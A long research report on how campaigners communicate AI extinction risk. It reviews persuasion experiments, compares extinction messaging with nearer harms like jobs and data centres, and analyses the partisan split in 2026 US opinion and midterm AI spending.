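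The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, mostly because people chose one of seven ranges and Kestin and Soares recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The 6-point rise in the average is a better summary.

People who knew less about the subject moved further. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

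| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense if the talk worked by telling people things they didn't know, and it fits the idea that messages have more effect when they are new. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people whom Soares had just astonished might have decided they had known very little, which would produce some of the same pattern. Also, the fall among experts comes from two people.

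The overall rise may have other explanations. People had spent an hour in a room with a speaker who expected them to agree, and some may have wanted to go along with him even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered the first survey but have no matching second one, and unimpressed people may have been more likely to leave. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors.

The audience was also unusually concerned about AI risk before Soares spoke. In the matched group, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll that used the same wording. The talk raised agreement to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. For a campaign, this is encouraging evidence that a live event can strengthen the views of people who attend, but those people mostly agree already.

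The event is relevant to the AI Impacts result because people's estimates rose even though Kestin raised counterarguments throughout. Perhaps it matters that he put them to someone who could answer. This is only a suggestion, because there was no comparison group and the rise might have been larger without any objections.

### Whether the change lasts

None of these studies reports a follow-up measurement. The Existential Risk Observatory did not study how long the effect it found lasted, but suggests, based on other research, that about half of such effects tend to persist. That estimate is too simple to apply here, because in the chatbot experiments alone, the share of the effect that remained ranged from nearly all after two months to about a seventh after five to ten months.

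The best clue comes from an experiment on a different question about AI. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tracked more than 1,500 American workers hired online. As part of the job, one group sorted expert comments about the benefits of AI, another sorted comments about its risks, and a comparison group sorted comments about the fashion industry.

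Several days later, the workers answered a survey, apparently from a different employer, about whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing and welfare. Workers who had read about risks, such as racial bias, had become less supportive. Those who had read about benefits, such as greater accuracy, had become more supportive, even if they were sceptical at first. An algorithm also managed some of the workers, which affected how they did the job but not their views on policy.

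Politeness probably doesn't explain this result, because the workers had no obvious reason to connect the survey with the job. They also had to read the comments closely to sort them, and nobody seemed to be trying to persuade them. A study of messages about AI catastrophe could use the same method.

Campaigners can't learn from the experiment how long fear of catastrophe lasts. Whether a welfare office should use an algorithm is a practical question with familiar examples, and a few days is a short time. The experiment also began in February 2023, when most people knew much less about AI. The comments moved people in both directions, so King's College London's conclusion that the public is open to information applies as much to information from a technology company as to information from a safety group.

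Researchers have yet to find, and then replicate, a change in belief about catastrophic AI risk that is still present after several months. Headlines would be a poor message to test. If they raised belief by 6 points and half of that remained at six months, researchers would need about 1,740 people per group at the final survey, using the earlier sample-size formula and assuming that people's earlier answers explain 60% of the variation. If only 14% remained, as in the longest chatbot follow-up, they would need about 22,000 per group.

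A long reading would be much easier to study. If it really raises fear of losing control by 15 points, a study would need about 280 or 3,600 people per group, depending on which of the same two assumptions holds. Researchers could give one group the reading alone, a second the reading with counterarguments, a third the reading with counterarguments and replies to them, and a fourth an unrelated article. Adding an opponent's advertisement to the six-month survey, as in the canvassing test proposed earlier, would show whether people who had already seen the objections were harder to talk out of their concern.

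## Leading with extinction or with nearer harms

Warning people about extinction can strengthen their belief in the danger, at least for a few minutes, but may not get them to act. Some campaigners therefore want to lead with nearer harms, such as lost jobs. Others want to open with extinction because it worries them most.

Two studies have directly compared extinction with nearer harms as themes for messages, and extinction came last in both. This is a problem for groups that want people to sign petitions and make phone calls about extinction. But the results don't settle which theme to lead with, because people who get involved over a nearer harm may push for laws that don't reduce the risk of extinction.

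### Jobs and children in the United States

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message of average appeal gets picked as most compelling about as often as least compelling, so it scores around zero.

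Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method stops people from rating everything highly, but it only ranks the messages against one another. The ranking could look the same whether the jobs messages raised petition signing by 10 points and the extinction messages by 8, or the jobs messages raised it by 1 point and the extinction messages not at all. The study had no comparison group and did not require anyone to sign anything. People are also poor judges of what changes their minds, as Graham and Coppock's comparison of self-reports with experiments showed.

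Each theme's score also depends on just three wordings. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. Some of the extinction messages may also have been weak, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

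Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt that jobs are the best theme for getting people to act. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about AI and automation, but AI still hasn't become a major political conflict in those countries.

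### Environmental harm in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Its own account, in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, describes a randomised trial of 11 arguments about different harms from AI, with 3,467 participants. The argument about environmental damage increased people's willingness to act the most. The argument about job losses ranked much lower, although job losses are the harm people mention most often unprompted. The argument about extinction came last.

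The trial's participants were British adults, and its results came out in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

Social Change Lab seems to have set the strongest argument at 100 and scaled the others against it, since the top score is exactly 100. The scores aren't percentages of people. Extinction came last but scored 14, so zero presumably doesn't mark the weakest argument. It may mean no effect, in which case the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one.

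A relative index doesn't show how large the effects are. If the environmental argument made an extra 10% of people willing to act, the job-loss argument added 5.8% and the extinction argument 1.4%, so the choice of theme matters a great deal. If the environmental argument added only 1%, the best and worst arguments differ by less than a percentage point.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show which argument produced the signatures or how many people would have signed without reading any of them. If participants were split evenly, about 315 read each argument. The difference in signing rates between any two arguments would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so only large differences would be detectable.

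The ranking may also not last. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, Social Change Lab planned to measure people's intentions and actions such as signing a petition or joining a group. Neither the proposal nor the Truthout article mentions a later survey. The ranking seems to depend on the news too. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok was at its peak.

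The proposal warns that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail to mobilise people outside it. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), another trial by the same organisation, tested five ways of defending protest rights on about 3,500 British adults. All five improved attitudes and three made people more willing to act, but only one changed what people did, raising clicks through to a real petition or a tool for contacting an MP by 2 points.

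That message told people that protest works, but a message about corporate power improved attitudes most. If messages about extinction also score badly because people can't see what they could do about it, a campaign might gain more by suggesting a believable action than by changing the subject.

The American and British studies differ on what should replace extinction. Jobs came first in the American study but far behind the environment in the British one. The American study tested no environmental messages, so it can't show whether they would have beaten jobs. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports growing worry about data centres' effects on electricity prices, power cuts and water, so environmental messages are worth testing.

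### Why data centres draw more people than extinction

The best evidence for leading with nearer harms may be what people already do. Truthout cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails. In a small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was dropped. By contrast, PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest ever, in London in February 2026.

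Comparing a march with a petition exaggerates the gap, since signing takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The data centre also threatened residents' own bills and surroundings. A local body could refuse it, and residents knew whom to write to and when the vote was.

An extinction campaign could copy some of this by organising around a particular bill, with a known date and a legislator whose vote is in doubt. Campaigns have mostly presented extinction to the public as a general alarm, which may partly explain its poor record.

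### Do reminders of death make people resist?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages partly through terror management theory. According to this theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, people manage their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their view of the world. A reminder of death makes them defend both more strongly. The researchers suggest that much of the public "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" warnings of extinction, but concede that applying the theory to AI is an inference without direct experimental evidence.

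The theory itself is in some doubt. In one of its best-known experiments, American students favoured an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it, and this preference was stronger among students who had written about their own death. Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and found no effect. Some of the laboratories had followed advice from the original researchers, but this made no difference to the result.

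Some of the theory's supporters reanalysed the data and found an effect in part of the sample, but other researchers analysed the data in many ways and found little support. A 2010 review had reported a sizeable average effect across 277 experiments, but journals' preference for positive results may have inflated it.

The theory predicts that people reminded of death cling to the views they already hold. Even if that is right, it doesn't clearly imply that they will reject warnings about AI. Someone who already distrusts technology companies might respond to the reminder by opposing those companies more strongly.

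The American message test doesn't fit the explanation very well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, even though such weapons bring mass death to mind at least as readily as AI does. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that the stories that finally made people search for "AI regulation" were about teenagers' suicides, so death doesn't seem to put people off when they can picture it happening to someone they know. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction raised belief in the danger instead of provoking denial.

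The paper's other explanations are more convincing. People underestimate how fast exponential growth is, so very rapid AI self-improvement seems unrealistic to them. They also engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for the paper, which credits it with moving opinion. The authors reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that the trouble with AI extinction as a message is its unfamiliarity. A campaign can reduce unfamiliarity by explaining the danger more concretely, but it could do little about a universal fear of death.

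### The case for leading with extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president gave the Harvard talk, leads with extinction because it wants a worldwide shutdown of the development of the most advanced AI systems. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set the goal of convincing the major powers to impose one, and argued that nothing less would prevent disaster. A law that makes chatbots safer for teenagers would not advance that goal. Few people would accept a worldwide halt to prevent job losses or high water use, so a group that wants one has to talk about extinction.

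MIRI's second reason is about trust. In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argued that listeners are more likely to see extinction as an obvious and serious danger when campaigners treat it as one. He argued that if campaigners sound embarrassed about extinction, or hide it behind something milder, listeners conclude that it is an embarrassing thing to believe.

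ControlAI works from a similar premise. Its Direct Institutional Plan is to tell lawmakers and the public plainly about the danger of superintelligence, then ask them to take a position. The statement it asks British lawmakers to support opens with the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. According to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*, ControlAI says more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties back its calls for safeguards.

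This is decent evidence that politicians will publicly support a warning about extinction, which many campaigners had doubted. It doesn't show that the warning worked better than another opening would have, because ControlAI didn't randomly assign lawmakers to different pitches. Supporting a statement is also much less risky for a politician than voting against the government.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, urges readers of *Feel powerless about AI risk?* to tell friends and colleagues frankly what worries them. It argues that people learn which views are sensible from those they trust. This seems plausible for a friend, but less so for an advertisement from a group that its audience doesn't know and has no particular reason to trust. None of these organisations cites an experiment in which candour about extinction raised trust.

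Much of the dispute is about which policies would be enough. If independent testing before release would prevent most catastrophes, it hardly matters whether the public demanded it out of worry about chatbots or about extinction. MIRI thinks that a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous before anyone releases it, and that tests could miss the danger. On that view, even if a campaign on nearer harms won every law it asked for, those laws might not prevent a catastrophe.

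### Does concern about one harm carry over to another?

Leading with a nearer harm makes more sense if worry about that harm makes people worry about other AI harms too. The most direct evidence comes from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, in which Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, read about its environmental costs, or read nothing.

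On a 0–100 scale, people who read about AI's environmental harms rated its effect on the environment about 15 points worse than the comparison group did. They also rated its effect on humanity in general about 5 points worse, so roughly a third of the change carried over to a question the text didn't address. Their expectations for their own lives and work fell a little too, but those results disappeared when the researchers left out their statistical adjustments.

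People seem to think of AI as a single technology. In the same experiment, a text about how AI can save energy in buildings made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, although the two technologies have little in common.

Taking a gloomier view of AI's effect on humanity is still far from believing that AI could escape human control, and the researchers asked their questions straight after the reading. Support for environmental regulation of AI companies rose by about 3 points, a result that would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-tailed test. The experiment therefore shows a gloomier mood carrying over to broader views of AI, but it doesn't yet show increased support for other policies.

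How much carry-over a campaign needs depends on how much better the nearer harm mobilises people. If Social Change Lab's index is proportional to the number of extra people who act, then for every 100 people who act after an environmental argument, 14 would act after an extinction argument. A group that cares only about catastrophe would then do better with the environment if more than 14% of those recruits later acted on catastrophic risk as well. An argument about jobs would recruit 58 people on the same scale, so the threshold would be about 24%.

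Those thresholds don't look impossibly high, but nobody has measured the share of people who move from one cause to the other. If someone signs a second petition because the same group emailed it to them, that is weak evidence that they have taken up the second cause.

### Where the pressure ends up

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about nearer harms will lead to laws that address more than those harms. For example, politicians who want to prevent suicides linked to chatbots could require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help with catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply merged into a single environmental agenda.

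They also admit that it could stall. Legislators may pass an age limit or require parental controls, and the public may then calm down while the larger problem remains. Britain's Online Safety Act shows both possibilities. The death of a teenager, Molly Russell, helped build support for a broad law with a regulator that can extend its rules, and the government has since moved to cover AI chatbots. But the law covers what users see and do online, and it gives the regulator no obvious way to stop a company from training an AI system that the company can't control.

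In 2025, California's legislature passed separate laws on the two kinds of harm. One covers companion chatbots, and the other requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The second law explicitly addresses catastrophe, so it is a poor example of concern about nearer harms leading to action on larger ones.

Campaigns against data centres are the most likely to end in a deal that has nothing to do with safety. According to Truthout, Google planned to cool a data centre in Uruguay with 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. After a public campaign, the company shrank the project, dropped the water cooling, and went ahead. The residents got much of what they wanted, but a group that had joined them because it feared superintelligence got very little.

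Opponents of Meta's planned data centre in the Dutch town of Zeewolde stopped the project. They lost the first council vote in December 2021, but an anti-data-centre party then took control of the council, the Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and Meta withdrew by July 2022. The Netherlands afterwards restricted the largest data centres to two sites. Meta could still build elsewhere, and its choice of which models to train was not restricted.

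A serious counterargument is that residents worried about noise and water may slow AI development more than any protest about extinction has. Local opposition reportedly stalled more than $156 billion of planned data-centre construction in the United States in 2025, and such delays could add up to a real shortage of computing power if companies have nowhere else to build. Even then, the delay would not determine how anyone uses the extra time.

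As AIPI's data-centre questions showed, support for a local ban can fall when the alternative improves. An AI safety group might welcome an alternative that included safety standards, but a company could offer cheaper electricity or a new school instead.

### When leading with a lesser concern misleads people

A group that worries about both lost jobs and extinction isn't lying when it talks about jobs first. Every campaign selects what to say, and people have a legitimate interest in hearing about harms that affect them. The charge of dishonesty is stronger when the reason the group gives for its position isn't its actual reason.

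One test of a group's stated reason is what it would do if the company fixed the problem. Suppose an AI safety organisation says it opposes a data centre because of its water use, and the developer switches to a cooling system that needs no water. If the organisation drops its opposition, water was its reason. If it starts talking about noise instead, the neighbours campaigning with it could fairly feel used.

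It also matters what people are asked to support. Safety tests would address the concerns of someone who signs a petition for them because of chatbots, even if the organisers have other aims. But if that person finds their name attached to a call for a worldwide halt, they have agreed to something they may not want.

Secrecy is also hard to keep up. Most AI safety groups have published their views on extinction, and Trippenbach and colleagues have published the plan to start with nearer harms and move on to catastrophic risk, so an opponent only needs to quote them. The simplest protection is to say, "We also worry that more advanced AI could escape human control." This might lose some support, but it leaves an opponent nothing to reveal.

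Some people will refuse to join a campaign about extinction because they think the danger is overblown and that talking about it helps AI companies advertise how powerful their products are. A separate organisation that sincerely cares about present harms can recruit them honestly. The two groups can support the same testing law for different reasons, as long as neither pretends to share the other's reasons.

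### Starting near and moving outward

A campaign can also combine the two messages. It can recruit people over a nearer harm and bring up catastrophe months later, explain the connection in a single conversation, or open with extinction and use nearer harms as evidence that the risk should be taken seriously. No published experiment seems to have compared these approaches.

The delayed version is the riskiest because it relies on people staying involved long enough to hear the second message, and they may then complain that the first was bait. People also show little sign of moving from one AI harm to broader concerns about AI on their own. Social Change Lab observed in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that campaigns against particular AI harms had stayed local and separate, whereas the campaigns that formed the climate movement had joined together.

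Explaining straight away how a nearer harm connects to extinction risk is more honest, but it works only if the two are connected. For example, if a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts although its developer meant to prevent that, the developer couldn't reliably make the system behave as intended. People who fear extinction worry about the same weakness in a much more capable system. A listener can follow that argument and see where it might fail, since a chatbot that gives terrible advice isn't trying to escape anyone's control.

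No such argument leads from a data centre's water use to extinction. At most, the two are linked because a few companies are making large decisions without asking anybody. This creates a trade-off, because the environment was the strongest theme in Britain but has the weakest logical link to losing control of AI. Harm to relationships, which is closer to the chatbot example, scored only 38. However, Social Change Lab's trial did not test children and AI companions as a separate theme, and children did well in the American test.

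Speakers who open with extinction and then turn to nearer harms avoid any suspicion that they are using those harms as bait. This order might also help people who are unfamiliar with the idea of extinction from AI, because a nearer harm gives them something to picture once they know what the speaker is worried about. But sceptics may have stopped listening by then.

### Choosing by target

A campaign that aims to convince people of catastrophic risk has to talk about catastrophic risk. The best evidence on messages about nearer harms shows only that they make people gloomier about AI, and people who hear only about AI's water use and effects on jobs have no particular reason to expect human extinction.

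A message meant to build support for a policy should open with a harm that the policy would address. Deaths linked to chatbots are a good argument for testing products before release, but a poor one for controlling systems that a company uses only internally. Since most people already favour safeguards, it may be more useful to ask which opening makes them hold out for a strong law when a legislator offers a weak one. Someone who wants testing to protect teenagers might settle for parental controls, but if they also fear loss of control over AI, they have a reason to keep asking for the stronger law.

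Leading with nearer harms has its clearest advantage in getting people to act, especially those who don't follow the subject. A group should treat its existing supporters differently, because they already worry about extinction. In the petition experiments, chatbots increased signing mostly among people who agreed with the cause, so supporters probably need a specific request more than a new reason.

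A single experiment could answer most of this. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a nearer harm alone, extinction alone, both with the nearer harm first, both with extinction first, or something unrelated. They would measure belief, support for a policy that addresses only catastrophic risk, and signatures on a real petition for that policy, and ask for people's opinions again some months later. If each group were as large as in the earlier sample-size example, the experiment would need 3,135 people to detect an immediate effect on opinion, fewer than took part in Social Change Lab's trial.

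The same study could test whether campaigners lose trust by leaving out their main concern. At the end of the first survey, a random half of each group would learn that the organisation behind the messages worries most about extinction. If trust fell sharply among people who had read only about the nearer harm, and much less among those who had heard about extinction from the start, the difference would measure how much trust campaigners lose when people discover the omission.

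## Keeping AI risk from becoming a partisan issue

A well-tested message about AI can still fail if voters come to see the subject as the other party's cause. This has already happened to climate change in the United States. By late 2026, Democrats and Republicans had begun to disagree about how worrying AI is, though they still agreed on most specific safeguards. President Trump had also told his supporters that the alarm about AI was a hoax.

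### How voters take up their party's position

An issue usually becomes partisan when leaders take opposing positions, news outlets report who stands where, and supporters adopt their own side's view. Political scientists use the term "party cue" for the signal that voters pick up.

Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, used repeated surveys of the same people to test whether voters choose candidates for their policies or adopt the policies of candidates they already prefer. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. By election day, people who liked the plan were more likely to be Bush voters than before. Lenz checked whether people's earlier opinions of the plan predicted later changes in their vote, or their earlier vote preferences predicted later changes in their opinions.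 Mostly, people who learned where the candidates stood adopted the view of the candidate they already preferred. He found the same pattern on most of the other policy issues he examined.

Surveys like these can't rule out that something else changed people's minds, but Barber and Pope (2019) tested the cue directly in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could truthfully tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him. So were people who called themselves conservatives, even when the policy was liberal.

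Many people have no settled view of AI policy, so learning their party leader's position could easily sway them, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them listening to other people. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave Americans arguments on 24 policy issues and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about equally well whether or not people had been told about it. If that holds for AI, Trump's opposition to a safety law would lower Republican support for it, but a good argument would still win some of that support back.

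### How climate change divided the parties

Climate change became a Democratic cause only over time. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. In the late 1990s, supporters of the two parties still had similar views on whether global warming had begun, but ten years later their views were far apart.

Republicans seem to have grown sceptical about climate change in reaction to Democrats such as Gore, and not only because they followed their own leaders. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) compared changes in public opinion with what politicians were saying in news coverage. It found that messages from Democratic politicians were more common than messages from Republicans, and that Republican scepticism grew in response to the Democratic messages. Many writers instead blame sceptics funded by the fossil-fuel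 industry.

This evidence is weaker than experimental evidence. Democrats talked more about climate in years when costly policies were also on the agenda, and Republicans may have disliked the policies more than the people proposing them. News coverage also leaves out much of what conservatives heard, for example on talk radio. Even so, the finding should concern AI campaigners. They would normally welcome a widely reported speech about extinction by a leading Democrat, but some Republicans may become less worried because of who gave it.

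### The party gap in the 2026 polls

Democrats have overtaken Republicans as the party more worried about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023. By June 2026, the figures were 49% and 56%. In between, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found the parties nearly even, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

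Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with people who follow their party closely taking cues from it, but Pew's figures don't show why concern changed.

Members of each party had more confidence in the government to regulate AI when their own party held the presidency. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Under Trump, the share fell to 61% among Republicans and rose to 74% among Democrats. In 2024 the parties were equally doubtful that companies would use AI responsibly, but two years later Democrats were 12 points more doubtful than Republicans.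 The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in an Axios Harris poll on the reputation of AI companies.

The partisan gap in any one poll depends heavily on the question. The table adds figures from the AI Policy Institute survey of likely voters, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). A minus sign means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

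| Answer | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want a formal review before release | AI Policy Institute, June | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Want a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Oppose a data centre in their area | Annenberg, June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC News, October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
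| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | ABC News, October | 66% | 36% | 30 |

Democrats and Republicans agree most about particular safeguards and least about inequality, which divided them long before AI. The question of whether the government has done too little is partly about Trump, since he runs it, so some Republicans who want strict rules may have been reluctant to criticise him by saying yes.

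The partisan gap on extinction risk also varies with the wording of the question. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (PJ Media, 2026) reports that majorities of both parties held this view. Republicans therefore seem more willing to accept that the danger exists than that it is high.

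Neither party has clearly won over voters who are worried about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A New York Times/Siena poll earlier in September gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Only about half of party supporters thought their own party would handle AI better (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

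### What leaders have told their supporters

In mid-September Trump dismissed the alarm about AI as a hoax. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that he blames it on Democrats. Trump has also argued that slowing AI down would give China an advantage. These are strong cues because they give supporters a position and a reason to distrust anyone who disagrees. A PJ Media columnist repeated the hoax claim within days and compared warnings about AI to the panic over COVID.

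Trump has since complicated the message. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which they would not need if there were nothing to worry about. A Republican could cite the president in support of outside testing, as long as nobody presents the testing as a rebuke to him.

On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a halt to new data centres. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, agrees with him in part, and both spoke at the same AI event in Washington in September. Other Republicans favour specific rules. Byron Donalds, whom Florida elected governor in November, has supported letting states regulate AI, and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

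It isn't clear how far Republican voters have followed Trump, because none of the polls above asked the same people the same question before and after his September remarks. An earlier shift suggests his influence has limits. In Annenberg's survey, the share of Republicans opposed to a data centre in their area rose from 39% in February–March to 54% in June–July, although the administration was promoting AI development throughout. But people may be easier to lead on a danger they have only read about than on a building near their home.

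### Rival AI money and the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on a race if it doesn't coordinate with the candidate.) Leading the Future wants light federal rules and gets its money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, back it. Both networks therefore rely on people who make money from AI.

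According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Much of this money went into contests between members of the same party. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to put the two networks' primary spending at $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores's race in Manhattan. (NDTV Profit's figures for that race total $23 million.) A week before the general election, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone into contested general-election races.

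Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 won and two were in races still uncalled, while 10 of Public First's 17 won. These results are weak evidence of what the money did, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In its largest general-election effort, its Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

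Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost. This claim is hard to reconcile with 41 wins out of 48 unless it covers only candidates who got money for the general election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports a tally in which the industry's side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November, but that tally includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent far more than the AI networks did.

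In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called data centres a major factor, and that most who opposed having one nearby backed Democrats. But Democrats were doing well across the country for other reasons, and, as Lenz would expect, people who already planned to vote Democratic may have named data centres because their candidates talked about them.

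The same exit poll found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican, so they now disagree with many of the politicians they elected. They could put pressure on those politicians or gradually adopt the party's view. A campaign to keep AI from becoming partisan aims largely for the first outcome.

Newly elected Democrats may make it harder to keep AI risk from becoming a partisan issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes leading Democrats who promise to use their majority against "AI billionaires" and to issue a great many subpoenas. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia talked about human extinction in his victory speech. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, a year of news coverage of such statements could push Republican voters away from the issue even if Republican leaders kept quiet.

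Public First's results could have a similar effect. The Democrats it backed did better than the Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Although it tried to support both parties, its record in the new Congress will therefore look more Democratic than its list of candidates did.

### Messengers from the audience's own side

The most direct response to messages that turn a party's voters against an issue is to have people those voters are likely to trust speak in support of it. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) reports a field test of this approach. A month-long campaign showed online videos to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts, with speakers including a former Republican congressman and a retired Air Force general. Republicans'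 belief that climate change was real, harmful and caused by people rose by several percentage points.

This result is encouraging because the audience had already heard decades of arguments about climate change and saw the advertisements outside a survey. An AI campaign might have at least as large an effect, since fewer Republicans have made up their minds about AI. But the study tested the speakers, arguments and targeting together, so it can't show how much the conservative speakers contributed.

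Speakers are also hard to find because their party can punish them. Bob Inglis, the former congressman in those videos, lost his seat in a 2010 Republican primary after supporting a carbon tax. Retired officers, pastors, sheriffs and parents, most of whom don't run for office, may be easier to recruit and no less credible. A speaker whom conservatives already regard as disloyal to Trump would probably do more harm than good.

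### Arguing from the audience's values

In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) tested moral reframing, which means appealing to an audience's own values. Some canvassers have adapted the technique for door-to-door conversations. Participants read one of several messages about the environment. One appealed to purity, a value that tends to matter more to conservatives, by describing pollution as contaminating people's bodies and the land. After reading it, conservatives held environmental views close to those of liberals.

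In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), the same researchers asked people to write arguments that would persuade the other side. Fewer than one in ten liberals appealed to values that conservatives tend to hold more strongly, and conservatives did no better at appealing to liberal values. Arguments that appealed to the audience's values worked better. For instance, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans.

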